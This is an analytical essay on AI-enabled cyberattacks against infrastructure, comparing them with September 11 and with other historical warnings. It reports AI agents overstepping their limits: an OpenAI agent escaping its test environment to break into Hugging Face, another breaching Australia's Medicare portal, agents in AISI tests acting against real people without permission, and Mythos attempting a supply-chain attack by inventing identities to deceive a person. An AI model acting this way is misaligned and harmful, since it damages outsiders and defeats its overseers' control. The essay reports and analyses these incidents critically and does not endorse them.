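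In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the AI hacking tools it was seeing gave attackers no capabilities beyond those a typical attacker already had. The tools made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which would help experienced criminals more than beginners.

### More targets at once

Cost is the best guide to how many targets an attacker could take on. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, about 60 percent less. At the lower price, a hundred attempts on similar networks would cost about $17,000. An attacker could also carry out the runs at the same time, whereas a human team would have to divide its attention.

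Labor has always limited how many organizations skilled intruders could attack, and AI greatly reduces the labor required. An attacker would still have to find targets and make use of whatever the AI obtained.

Officials have begun to see this in real attacks. On November 24, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving AI agents and software originally written to test defenses. The agents were faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, and they learned from failures immediately. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to break into the European Commission in October.

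Three weeks earlier, experts had still seen no general surge in exploitation. That and the "marked rise" reported by the NCSC can both be true if attackers were mostly using AI to do what they had previously done without it. The share of attacks involving AI would then rise faster than the total number of attacks. The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, so outsiders cannot tell how large it was.

### Attacks without a human in charge

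An AI acting without a human in charge may be carrying out an attack that a person ordered, or it may be attacking something that nobody told it to attack.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that people had ordered but that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as "conducted almost entirely by AI." In its report on the campaign, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic believed the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations and got into a few.

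In that campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Models have improved a great deal since then. But the attackers were a well-organized group that already knew how to spy, so the campaign provides little evidence of what a novice could do with AI.

The second sense covers several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which found new flaws and escaped its test environment. In June, another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but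 called the incident "completely unacceptable."

Other companies had this problem too. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. The test involved seven models and 122 runs. In an October follow-up, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI had also found that GPT-6 Astra took such actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

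These cases are strong evidence that agents can attack outsiders without instructions, since the companies and AISI had strong reasons to prevent such attacks and failed to. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, because most of the known cases occurred during security tests in which testers had told the agents to break into something and had often switched off the agents' safeguards. The agents seem to have been pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means, and nobody has shown that any of them wanted to harm the people affected.

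However, an agent could damage a water plant accidentally. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that industrial systems, unlike office computers, can malfunction when they receive unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed break-in attempt may disrupt them. An agent that entered such a network while looking for something else could therefore stop a pump. This is close to Paul Nakasone's scenario of a group losing control of its agents, and it would require no knowledge of the plant.

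### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos detected 23,000 potential flaws in about 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Someone still has to check each flaw, write a fix if it is real, and persuade users to install it. Software makers have done much of this work, and in the months after June 2026 they issued fixes at record rates.

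Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless argued in September that AI would help attackers more, at least in the short term. He thought that autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's agent crashes a computer, the attacker can try elsewhere, but if a water company's defensive agent wrongly shuts off a pump, the company has caused the kind of outage it was trying to prevent.

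A fix can increase the danger for a while, because publishing it reveals to attackers that a flaw exists. SecurityWeek notes that freely available models with their safeguards off can build working attacks, which makes the time between a fix's release and its installation more dangerous. That time may be a day for an office computer but years for a pump controller, partly because operators often lack staff and money. If AI finds flaws in a controller faster than its owners can repair them, the discoveries may help an attacker more than the utility.

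The NCSC said that current AI tools leave many signs of their activity, which defenders can use to detect an attack, although future versions may be stealthier. Paul Shaver, of the security firm Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Both could be right about different tools, but a small utility that does not monitor its network would miss even an intruder that leaves many signs.

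The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen. Many of the water utilities that hackers hit in July 2026 could have protected themselves by setting a proper password, without a software update. AI's skill at finding new flaws mattered less for these utilities than old flaws that nobody had fixed.

### The steps to physical harm

AI clearly makes it easier to enter a network, the first of the five steps from a break-in to physical harm. The models that solved Zero Energy took over a well-secured office network without help, and attackers are using AI to break into real organizations.

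US agencies have confirmed that attackers are also using AI to prepare attacks on industrial equipment. In August 2026 they warned of an "active threat" to Siemens controllers, which energy, water and farming companies use (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Unidentified hackers were using AI to write attack programs and were looking for internet-connected controllers in the US. The agencies warned that attackers could disrupt industrial processes or cause safety incidents, but they described only reconnaissance and preparation.

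It is less clear what AI contributed to the attacks that did disrupt utilities that summer. The water utilities' poor passwords would explain the July damage whether or not the hackers used AI, although *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) ran in Axios under a headline about AI "supercharging hacks of everyday utilities." In the earlier Mexican case, Dragos did find that a language model had helped attackers target water infrastructure.

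Cooling Tower, a simulated range, gives the best evidence on moving from an office network to operational technology. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 runs. Models that are better at breaking into office networks will probably reach industrial equipment more often, but the simulation had no defenders.

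AI can also help attackers plan what to do at a plant. Researchers at the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to achieve particular objectives. Three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32 percent, and the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why the results varied so much. The models planned the attacks but did not carry them out. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells security to the companies they would worry.

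In another test, researchers found that Claude could help develop strategies for attacking a type of controller that water utilities use (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). Together these tests suggest that AI can supply some of the engineering knowledge that terrorists and criminals have lacked. But the Frenos researchers gave their models the information about the targets. A real attacker would have to steal it, as the Chinese hackers in Littleton stole details of operating procedures, and then adapt the plan to the target plant's equipment. AI would help the attacker read stolen documents faster, but it could not tell whether they were out of date.

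No public case or test shows AI carrying out either of the last two steps, which are defeating the safety systems of a working plant and preventing its staff from switching to manual control. Mechanical safety devices and manual controls limit an AI as much as a human hacker. But an AI could act faster, leaving operators less time to notice a problem. This would matter most at plants that have few staff or have given up manual operation.

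An attacker with many targets would not need AI to be reliable. A 30 percent success rate, as on Cooling Tower, is poor for someone trying to disable a particular power plant, because each failure may alert the owners. If the same rate held for real utilities, an attacker who tried a hundred would reach the controls of about 30. Most of those would probably suffer only an interruption, but all of them would need engineers and spare parts in the same week.

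## How far AI-enabled attacks resemble September 11

AI models can do more for an attacker in 2026 than they could a year earlier. Officials who invoke September 11 also say governments are treating this danger as they treated al-Qaeda before the attacks. In their statements from the summer of 2026, these officials compare different things, though they use similar language.

### Who makes the comparison

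The House Intelligence Committee's review of August 31, the broadest of these statements, warns that "the next 9/11 might not look like 9/11" but could be just as grave. The committee surveyed threats under ten headings, including drones, foreign propaganda and economic espionage, and Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimated that about a tenth of the text dealt with AI.

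When the committee discusses terrorists using AI, it worries mainly about weapons of mass destruction, such as a germ weapon built with a model's help. It treats the hacking of water and power systems as a separate danger that AI will probably accelerate. The committee draws its most direct parallel with 2001 when it calls the country's defenses against foreign spies "eerily similar" to its counterterrorism before the attacks. The review does not find that an AI attack on the grid is the next September 11, though Crawford came closer to saying so in his speech at the memorial.

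Crawford had already told a hearing in May that the country was again in a "blinking red situation," a phrase borrowed from George Tenet, according to New India Abroad's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is fraying*. Frank Cilluffo, who had doubted in 2001 that al-Qaeda would turn to hacking, also used the phrase when he testified in July. AI was at most a small part of his warning, which covered Chinese hacking operations, Russian sabotage, Iranian proxies and the lessons of drone warfare in Ukraine. He complained that officials investigate incidents one at a time, even when they are part of an enemy's campaign.

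Ben Buchanan testified at the same July hearing. He was the White House's special adviser for AI under President Biden, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In the testimony that the committee quotes, he compares institutions and does not predict an attack. He said the government in 2001 could not take seriously a threat outside its usual categories or connect what different agencies knew. He called AI a similar challenge "in its own way" because the technology is changing faster than institutions are and the most important information comes from private companies.

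Jen Easterly's August essay, reprinted in the Oman Observer, is about AI agents that attack without instructions. She compares two incidents to the flight-school memo: the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic agent's attempt to plant malicious code in open-source software. The Anthropic agent invented identities to trick a person into running the code. Neither incident did serious harm, which Easterly thinks makes them "easy to dismiss." She also mentions a terrorist getting a model's help with a biological weapon, but none of her evidence is about terrorists.

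Philip Bobbitt's September 10 essay in the New York Times is about people who use AI to carry out attacks. In the passage Lawson quotes, he predicts an AI-designed cyberattack on critical infrastructure, with finance and health care among the possible targets. He also warns of an engineered germ released by a small group or even "nihilistic individuals." He calls both predictable and says the country is again failing to take the steps that could prevent them.

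Bobbitt's warning is about an enemy, as the warnings of 2001 were, but Easterly's mostly is not. Evidence for one therefore does little to support the other. The Hugging Face incident shows that a company lost control of its agents, but not that terrorists could direct such agents against a power station. The two dangers also require different monitoring. An intelligence agency can follow a hostile group, but when a company tests an agent on its own computers, usually only the company can see what the agent is doing.

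### A test for historical comparisons

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian who later became a senior adviser to the 9/11 Commission, taught officials at Harvard how to check historical comparisons like these. *Thinking in Time* (1986) describes their method. Officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the likenesses and differences between the present and the past event. The purpose is to see the present more clearly, so a precedent can be useful even when it fits badly.

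One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, health officials thought of the 1918 influenza, which had killed tens of millions. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but no epidemic came, and officials stopped the program after some of those vaccinated developed a paralyzing illness. The officials had committed themselves because of a possible likeness to 1918, before they knew whether the virus was spreading.

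Part of the case for worrying about AI is well established. Officials know that AI agents can take over a well-secured test network and have broken into real networks without being told to, and that hackers have disrupted American water utilities. It is unclear how much AI would help a terrorist damage a working plant, or whether China could use its access to cause a long blackout. Bobbitt also assumes that someone who wants to cause a catastrophe will choose an AI-enabled cyberattack to do it.

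The table compares the two situations on seven points.

| Point | Before September 11 | AI-enabled attacks in 2026 | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary and intent | One group that had declared war on the US | States, criminals and hackers with different aims, or nobody if an agent acts unasked | Weak |
| Specificity of warning | Actor and country, sometimes a method | Method and type of target, seldom an actor | Partial |
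| Who holds the information | Several federal agencies | AI companies, security firms, utilities and agencies | Strong |
| Novelty of method | Two old tactics combined | Mostly old tactics, faster and against more targets | Fairly strong |
| Possible attackers | One organization, with dozens of people in the plot | Unknown, probably growing | Weak |
| Publicity of the warning | Mostly secret | Speeches, hearings and newspapers | None |
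| Defender's ability to act | Government could give orders to airlines | Thousands of owners, but well-known basic defenses | Partial |

### Adversaries and plots

Bin Laden openly declared war on the United States in 1996, and in 1998 he called on Muslims to kill Americans, including civilians. His followers then bombed two American embassies and a destroyer. No government or group has announced in the same way that it will use AI to attack American infrastructure. China denies being in the infrastructure's networks, and criminals mostly want money.

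Hackers linked to Iran are the closest match. They have claimed attacks on water utilities, returned to the same kinds of targets, and begun to tamper with safety systems. That progression somewhat resembles al-Qaeda's, although the hackers' attacks have done far less harm. The public record does not show that AI did a substantial part of the work in these attacks, so a warning about these hackers would be just as justified if AI did not exist.

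The most important difference is that a plot was already under way in August 2001. Khalid al-Mihdhar, Nawaf al-Hazmi and the other hijackers were in the United States, and officials could in principle have found and arrested them. Most warnings about AI describe what a model could help someone do, so officials have no particular group to look for. They can strengthen defenses or restrict the tools, but they cannot end the danger by arresting people.

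The lack of public evidence for an AI-enabled plot is only weak evidence that none exists, because a newspaper reader in August 2001 would have found no sign of the September 11 plot.

The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon is the closest parallel to the hijackers who were already in the country before September 11, because it has gained access to American networks and stayed there. But al-Qaeda's men meant to strike as soon as they were ready, while China may never use its access. The operation also began before AI could have contributed much, so it supports a comparison between September 11 and China's preparations better than one between September 11 and AI-enabled attacks.

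Representative Josh Gottheimer, who helped lead the House review, thinks AI is the greater danger because an attack that uses it needs fewer people. The September 11 attacks "took years of planning, training camps, and dozens of people," he said at the July hearing, while AI lets a small cell or a hostile government "move at machine speed" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026)). If he is right, officials will have fewer chances to discover a plot. The 9/11 Commission could list ten missed opportunities partly because so many people had traveled, taken lessons and talked to one another. According to the House review, homegrown extremists also often leave few of the traces that the reforms after 2001 were meant to find.

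Gottheimer's argument is convincing for break-ins but less so for physical damage, which still requires knowledge of a particular plant. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) said the global jihadi movement was too fractured to mount an operation as sophisticated as September 11, though they considered the terrorist threat from new technology equally dangerous. The number of people who can attempt an attack may therefore grow faster than the number who can do serious harm. If so, officials would probably see many clumsy attempts before a successful one. They had no such warning before September 11, because al-Qaeda had not previously tried to crash an airliner into a building.

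### What the warnings specify

The warnings about AI can be compared with those of 2001 on five details: the actor, the country, the method, the target and the date. Bobbitt gives the country and a general method, but his possible targets include any internet-connected network on which the country relies, and he names no attacker or date in the quoted passage. The House review is even less specific about what terrorists might do to infrastructure with AI. Gizmodo pointed out that the damning part of the 2001 record was that agents had known who some of bin Laden's men were and lost track of them, rather than a general awareness of his aims. It found nothing comparable in the committee's warning about AI, and no specific measure that would follow from it.

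According to an October 2026 Axios report, summarized in Lawson's essay on such scenarios, AI companies expect a major attack within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections, or power and water. They did not name an attacker. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, researchers imagine that an attack has already happened and work out which mistakes might have allowed it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how it would occur, which are easier to check than the companies' forecast.

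The most specific warnings of 2026 came from technical agencies and did not mention September 11. The August alert about Siemens controllers, for example, named the equipment at risk, so a water company that owns one can immediately disconnect it from the internet. The alert did not identify the hackers, but the company can protect itself without knowing who they are, whereas in 2001 the two men's names were the most useful information the government had.

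### Knowledge outside the government

Buchanan's comparison is the most accurate of the four because the people who need to act still depend on information that others hold. The CIA did not tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. In 2026, Hugging Face could see an intrusion by agents that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI took days to make the connection, and Australia's government did not hear of the Medicare breach for months.

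Companies have also found foreign hackers whom the government missed, so a president now depends for early warning on companies that do not work for him. The House review says that Russia's SolarWinds operation, which hid malicious code in updates to widely used software, went undetected for a year, and that Chinese hackers went undetected for years. The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds operation in 2020, and Microsoft exposed the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in 2023.

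That makes the problem harder than in 2001. Clinton or Bush could have ordered the CIA and FBI to share what they knew. AI companies are competitors, and they may fear lawsuits or lost customers if they report an accident. The government also has to share what it knows. The House committee found that secrecy rules still keep useful intelligence from state and local officials, and local governments run many of the country's water utilities. A utility might have records of an intrusion into its computers but not the secret report that explains them.

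In some ways the companies have been more open than the agencies were. Anthropic published its account of the Chinese spying campaign, and both Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in cryptography before announcing them. But the companies decide what to disclose, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have withheld.

### A public warning

In 2001 most of the warnings were secret, so few people could have pressed the government to act on them. But the warning about AI has been on front pages and in congressional hearings. In early December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, testified to two House subcommittees about three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson 2026), he asked Congress to help the country "weather the coming storm."

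The warning about AI-enabled attacks has also reached senior officials quickly. After Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, the heads of major banks met urgently with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell on April 7, 2026, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Clarke, by contrast, waited more than seven months for cabinet members to meet on al-Qaeda.

In July, members of Congress also took part in an exercise that simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

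It is therefore hard to say that governments have failed to imagine an AI-enabled attack. Yet Crawford said the country could not repeat that "failure of imagination," according to IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026). The phrase fits better if it means a failure to follow up on an attack people had already imagined.

Publicity probably helped in December 1999, but it also has drawbacks. Public warnings change as people repeat them, as Senator Warner's remark about Mythos did, and people who hear a new warning every week have little reason to treat any of them as urgent. Lawson thinks that talk of exotic dangers distracted officials before September 11, and would expect it to distract them again.

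Both kinds of attack use mostly familiar methods. This similarity weakens the argument's second premise, since the strangeness of the method alone can't explain why governments are failing to act.

### The ability to act

The federal government could have made an attack like September 11 harder by giving orders to a small number of airlines. After the attacks it required stronger cockpit doors, and airlines had fitted them to thousands of aircraft by the spring of 2003. A comparable order for water would have to reach about 50,000 community systems, many with only a few employees. Bessent and Powell could get the leaders of the largest banks into one meeting, but the water sector has too many operators for that.

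Defenders already know what to do. Basic precautions would have prevented or limited most of the attacks on utilities so far. These precautions work against any intruder, so a utility can adopt them without being warned who will attack.

Politicians also disagree about how to respond to the warning. After AI models hacked real systems during tests, House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The public could not have had this dispute in the summer of 2001, because it did not know about most of the warnings. A delay caused by political disagreement may be just as dangerous as one caused by ignorance, but another commission report about missed signals would do little to prevent it.

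### What could still be a surprise

People can expect an attack and still be unprepared for its timing, target, method or scale.

A government planning an attack would choose a moment that suited it, such as the opening days of a war over Taiwan. Russia attacked Poland's energy system during a winter storm, a few days after Christmas. An AI agent could enter a control system by accident on any day, with no political crisis to put anyone on guard. The AI companies' estimate of 6 to 12 months is too broad to help a power company decide when to put more engineers on duty.

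A recent series of outages shows that both the target and the method can be unexpected. In November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the insurer Allstate, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency. Officials said that neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible. The failures seem to have come from attempts to repair flaws that AI had found, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*. Officials had warned about attackers all year, but defenders working in a hurry apparently caused some of the year's most visible disruption. An attacker could disguise malicious code as an urgent repair, or strike while technicians assume that another update has gone wrong.

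Easterly told Axios that attackers could also exploit the AI systems that companies increasingly let make decisions for them. An attacker could feed such a system false information so that it causes harm while working exactly as designed. A utility might then search its network for an intruder and find only its own software following what looked like a reasonable instruction.

The damage from AI-enabled attacks could grow so slowly that its scale surprises people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that AI's strongest supporters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become "a way of life." If so, no single day may ever resemble September 11, even if the total damage is enormous. Someone waiting for a "next 9/11" might dismiss each outage as too small to count and never add them up. To address a similar problem, the House committee urges intelligence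 agencies to look for patterns of small actions as well as single attacks.

### Other precedents

Brian O'Neill warns in *The Danger of Preparing for the Last Surprise* (2026) that the lessons of one catastrophe should not define how people see the next. The House review gives an example. The committee says in *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (Byers, 2026) that for nearly 20 years the country had an "understandable myopia" about terrorism and did not concentrate on hostile states. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the committee that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. By concentrating on terrorism, officials were applying the lesson of September 11, and the Chinese hackers entered American networks in those same years.

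Pearl Harbor fits a Chinese attack better than September 11 does. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast about an "AI Pearl Harbor" discussed whether the November outages were a warning of one. In 1941 the United States faced a known state with known forces during a worsening crisis, and was surprised mainly by the time and place of the attack. China is also a state, and it could lose cities, trade and armed forces in a war, so the threat of retaliation may restrain it as it could not restrain bin Laden. Pearl Harbor is a much worse comparison for attacks by terrorists, criminals and stray agents. The comparison could also mislead people about China, because Japan's fleet had to cross an ocean to attack, whereas the Volt Typhoon hackers are already inside some of the networks.

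The computer worms of the early 2000s are a less dramatic precedent but may be a better guide to the near future. According to an essay in Lawfare, SQL Slammer "crippled global Internet activity" in January 2003, and other worms took down large parts of the internet every few months. They spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. AI agents might find different weaknesses in different networks, which would make them harder to stop with a single fix. The worms did a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe, and companies responded by improving how they updated software and recovered from infections.

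The year 2000 problem required repair work similar to today's. A known type of fault ran through an enormous number of programs, and owners had to find and fix it in each one. American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on this. The repairs caused some trouble, and one faulty fix cut off information from American spy satellites for several days. Otherwise little went wrong on January 1. People still argue over whether the spending prevented a disaster or the danger had always been small, since some countries that spent much less also had few failures. But everyone knew the deadline, and nobody was trying to exploit the fault. AI keeps finding new flaws, so the repair work now has no end date.

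The 2008 financial crisis, one of Easterly's own examples, resembles the cyber threat in how information and risk are spread among private companies. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments for many large banks. Each bank knew about its own contracts, but few people understood how much depended on AIG until it nearly collapsed. Utilities, hospitals and banks may similarly rely on the same few software suppliers without knowing it, so one failure could affect all of them. The comparison is weaker for recovery, because the Federal Reserve could create money within hours to stop a panic, while a power company that loses a large transformer may wait years for a replacement.

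For AI agents that attack without being told to, the Challenger disaster is a better precedent than any attack. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold would make the seals less reliable, and their superiors overruled them. No enemy was involved, and the engineers' warning about a particular part on a particular morning was more specific than anything officials knew about September 11. Easterly worries that AI companies will make the same mistake with agents whose break-ins have so far done little harm. Her argument would be almost as strong if she left out al-Qaeda and compared those break-ins with the damaged seals.

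## Deciding which warnings to act on

The argument's fourth premise is that acting before the first AI-enabled attack on infrastructure costs less than waiting for it. Few people would dispute this if the attack were certain and easy to prevent, but officials hear more warnings than they can act on. They need a way to choose among them, and Clarke has proposed one.

### The Cassandra coefficient

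In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy study disasters that followed an expert's unheeded warning, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. They call these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They accept that people are right to ignore most predictions of doom, and that people act on some warnings that then prove false. They use a score, the Cassandra coefficient, to find warnings that are probably accurate but at risk of being ignored.

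The coefficient has four components and 24 factors. The table gives the main ones.

| Component | Main factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Whether such a thing has happened before; whether it sounds outlandish; how large it is; whether a response is available |
| The decision-makers | Whether responsibility is spread among many people; whether they have other plans; whether they understand the evidence; whether they settle for half measures |
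| The person warning | Technical expertise; reliance on data; a sense of personal responsibility; an off-putting personality |
| The critics | Whether they challenge the data or just dismiss it; whether they have a personal or professional stake; whether they demand proof that would come too late |

Users weigh the factors and rate each component high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times (2017). Garber (2017), in a review for the National Defense University, notes that Clarke and Eddy deliberately rejected a formula for combining the ratings and prefer an analyst's judgment. Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning is probably the most important of the four components.

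The score is easy to misread. The Washington Times took it to be the likelihood that people will accept a warning, while IBM, in a blog post for security managers, took it to be the likelihood that the event will happen. The factors make this confusion likely because many of them explain why people ignore warnings, which has little to do with whether the warnings are true. For example, a president with other plans will resist a false warning as readily as a true one.

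The first factor in the table, which Clarke and Eddy call "initial occurrence syndrome," resembles the argument's second premise. Clarke writes that Bush's officials could not really believe in an al-Qaeda attack inside the country because it had never happened before, but jihadists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. September 11 was a first only if described narrowly, as an attack with airliners or one that killed thousands.

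Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, applied the coefficient to the Madoff case. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had correctly told regulators six times that Madoff was running a fraud. The blogger found that 10 of the 24 factors supported the warning, 8 clearly did not, and 6 were unclear but probably did not. He rated the person warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. Based on those ratings, he would have given the warning fairly low priority, even though it was one of the book's own cases. He also applied the coefficient to the warnings about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and reached only a firm "maybe."

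### The book's chapters on AI and control systems

Clarke and Eddy also applied the coefficient to people whose warnings events had not yet tested. Two of these warnings bear on infrastructure.

The AI chapter is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks an AI much more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity. In a related GeekWire article, Clarke and Eddy write that he fears such a program would use the internet to take control of whatever is connected to it, including electrical infrastructure, telecommunications and factories. Nobody would have ordered this attack, so it resembles Jen Easterly's scenario of stray agents more than Philip Bobbitt's scenario of terrorists. Yudkowsky told them that superintelligence might be 5, 40 or 60 years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act.

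The blogger Bayesian Investor thought the chapter described Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but misreported what other experts believed. The book says that nearly all experts expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within 70 years. Bayesian Investor put the share at less than half. Such an error matters because someone scoring a warning needs to know how many experts share it.

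Scores can also go out of date. In 2017 many readers would have found the idea of a program breaking into other people's computers without being told to outlandish. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, that part of Yudkowsky's warning no longer sounds so strange, although the agents involved were far from superintelligent.

The chapter on connected devices features Joe Weiss, an industrial control systems engineer who has known Clarke since 2001. He argues that security experts concentrate on office networks and neglect the sensors and controllers that run machinery. He also warned that attackers could use Aurora, the weakness that engineers in Idaho had demonstrated on a generator in 2007, to bring down the grid for 9 to 18 months (Weiss, 2018). No such blackout has followed, but Weiss had said only that one was possible.

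Weiss appears to do very well on reliance on data, because he has collected cases for years. NettedAutomation's *The Cassandra Coefficient and ICS Cyper* (2017) quotes his total of more than 950 cases, over 1,000 deaths and over $50 billion in direct damage. The announcement of a talk by Weiss (2022) gives more than 11 million incidents and 34,000 deaths. These totals seem impossible to reconcile with a public record in which no cyberattack has killed a large number of people.

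The explanation is mainly that Weiss used the word "cyber" broadly. In testimony to a Senate committee, he applied it to anything electronic that affects a control system, including bad design, careless testing and electromagnetic interference. That definition makes sense for an engineer, since a faulty controller can kill people whether or not anyone attacked it, but a reader who took his totals as a count of attacks would be badly misled. His total also grew about ten-thousandfold in five years, so he almost certainly changed what he was counting. One scorer could rate him high for having more data than anyone else, while another could rate him low because few of the cases are public and the totals are so unstable.

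### Scoring the warning about AI

For most factors, the evidence also supports more than one rating of the warning that an AI-enabled attack will cripple American infrastructure.

| Factor | Reason for a high score | Reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing like it has happened | No computer attack has crippled the country | Attackers hit over 100 water utilities in July 2026 |
| A response is available | Passwords, updates and manual controls work against any intruder | Many small utilities lack the staff and money |
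| Responsibility is spread out | AI companies, utilities and agencies each hold part of it | The Treasury and Federal Reserve quickly called in the big banks |
| Technical expertise | AISI's testers | Bobbitt, whose field is law and strategy |
| Reliance on data | Many tests of breaking into networks | No public test against a working plant's safety systems |
| Critics dismiss the warning | Some people call it hype and stop there | Sean Lawson argues from the historical record |

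The evidence on expertise and data is much stronger for break-ins than for physical damage. A scorer would rate both factors high for the warning "AI will break into many utilities," but should rate reliance on data low for "AI will black out a region for weeks." People who warn about AI often move from the first claim to the second, and a reader could not tell from the score that they had done so.

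Clarke is a poor Cassandra on this subject by his own standards. He told Big Think that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before, and contrasted them with people who predict a new one every year. Clarke had been predicting disastrous computer attacks since 1998 and had also warned of al-Qaeda. Bobbitt, who presents his 1999 memo as a reason to believe him now, would fail the same test. By that test, a history of warnings is a reason for doubt, although the argument's supporters see an earlier successful warning as a qualification. Counting a person's right and wrong forecasts, as researchers did with Canadian intelligence analysts, is better than either approach.

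The list of factors also omits the financial or professional stake of the person giving the warning. It does include the critics' stake, and Clarke's example is the tobacco industry, which paid experts to say that smoking was safe. Many of the warnings of 2026 came from companies that sell security products or would benefit from particular rules. Clarke was advising an AI security company when he and Eddy wrote about Yudkowsky. A financial interest does not make a warning false, but a scorer should consider the interests of both sides.

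Another of Clarke's tests is whether people invite others to disprove their warning. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports him saying that Cassandras show their data to other experts and tell them, "prove me wrong." AISI's warnings meet this test fairly well because the institute publishes its success rates and lists how its test networks differ from real ones. A warning of a catastrophe on an unspecified date meets it poorly, since nobody can disprove it. IBM quotes Clarke's advice that decision-makers who cannot disprove a warning should "keep an eye on it." That is reasonable if monitoring takes few resources, but it gives vague warnings an advantage over precise ones.

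### What the successful warnings leave out

A more basic objection is that Clarke and Eddy chose their past cases because the warnings came true. They started with disasters, found an expert who had predicted each one, and looked for what the experts had in common. Even if every one of them was a data-driven specialist with an off-putting personality, this method would not show how many similar specialists had warned of disasters that never came.

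The blogger Bayesian Investor knows this problem from the stock market. In their book, Clarke and Eddy praise an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. Bayesian Investor replied that thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. Clarke and Eddy mention a few failed warnings, such as the Y2K crisis and a 1970s prediction of worsening famines, but spend little time on them.

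They are also inconsistent about how much the coefficient can show. In the book they decline to endorse the people they score and leave the verdict to the reader. But in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke wrote that the world is ignoring experts "who are very likely to be right." To support that, he would need to know how often high-scoring warnings are false. A reader named Ralph Gonzalez commented under the article that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic slump in each. A few of those predictions would come true, but that wouldn't show he was good at forecasting.

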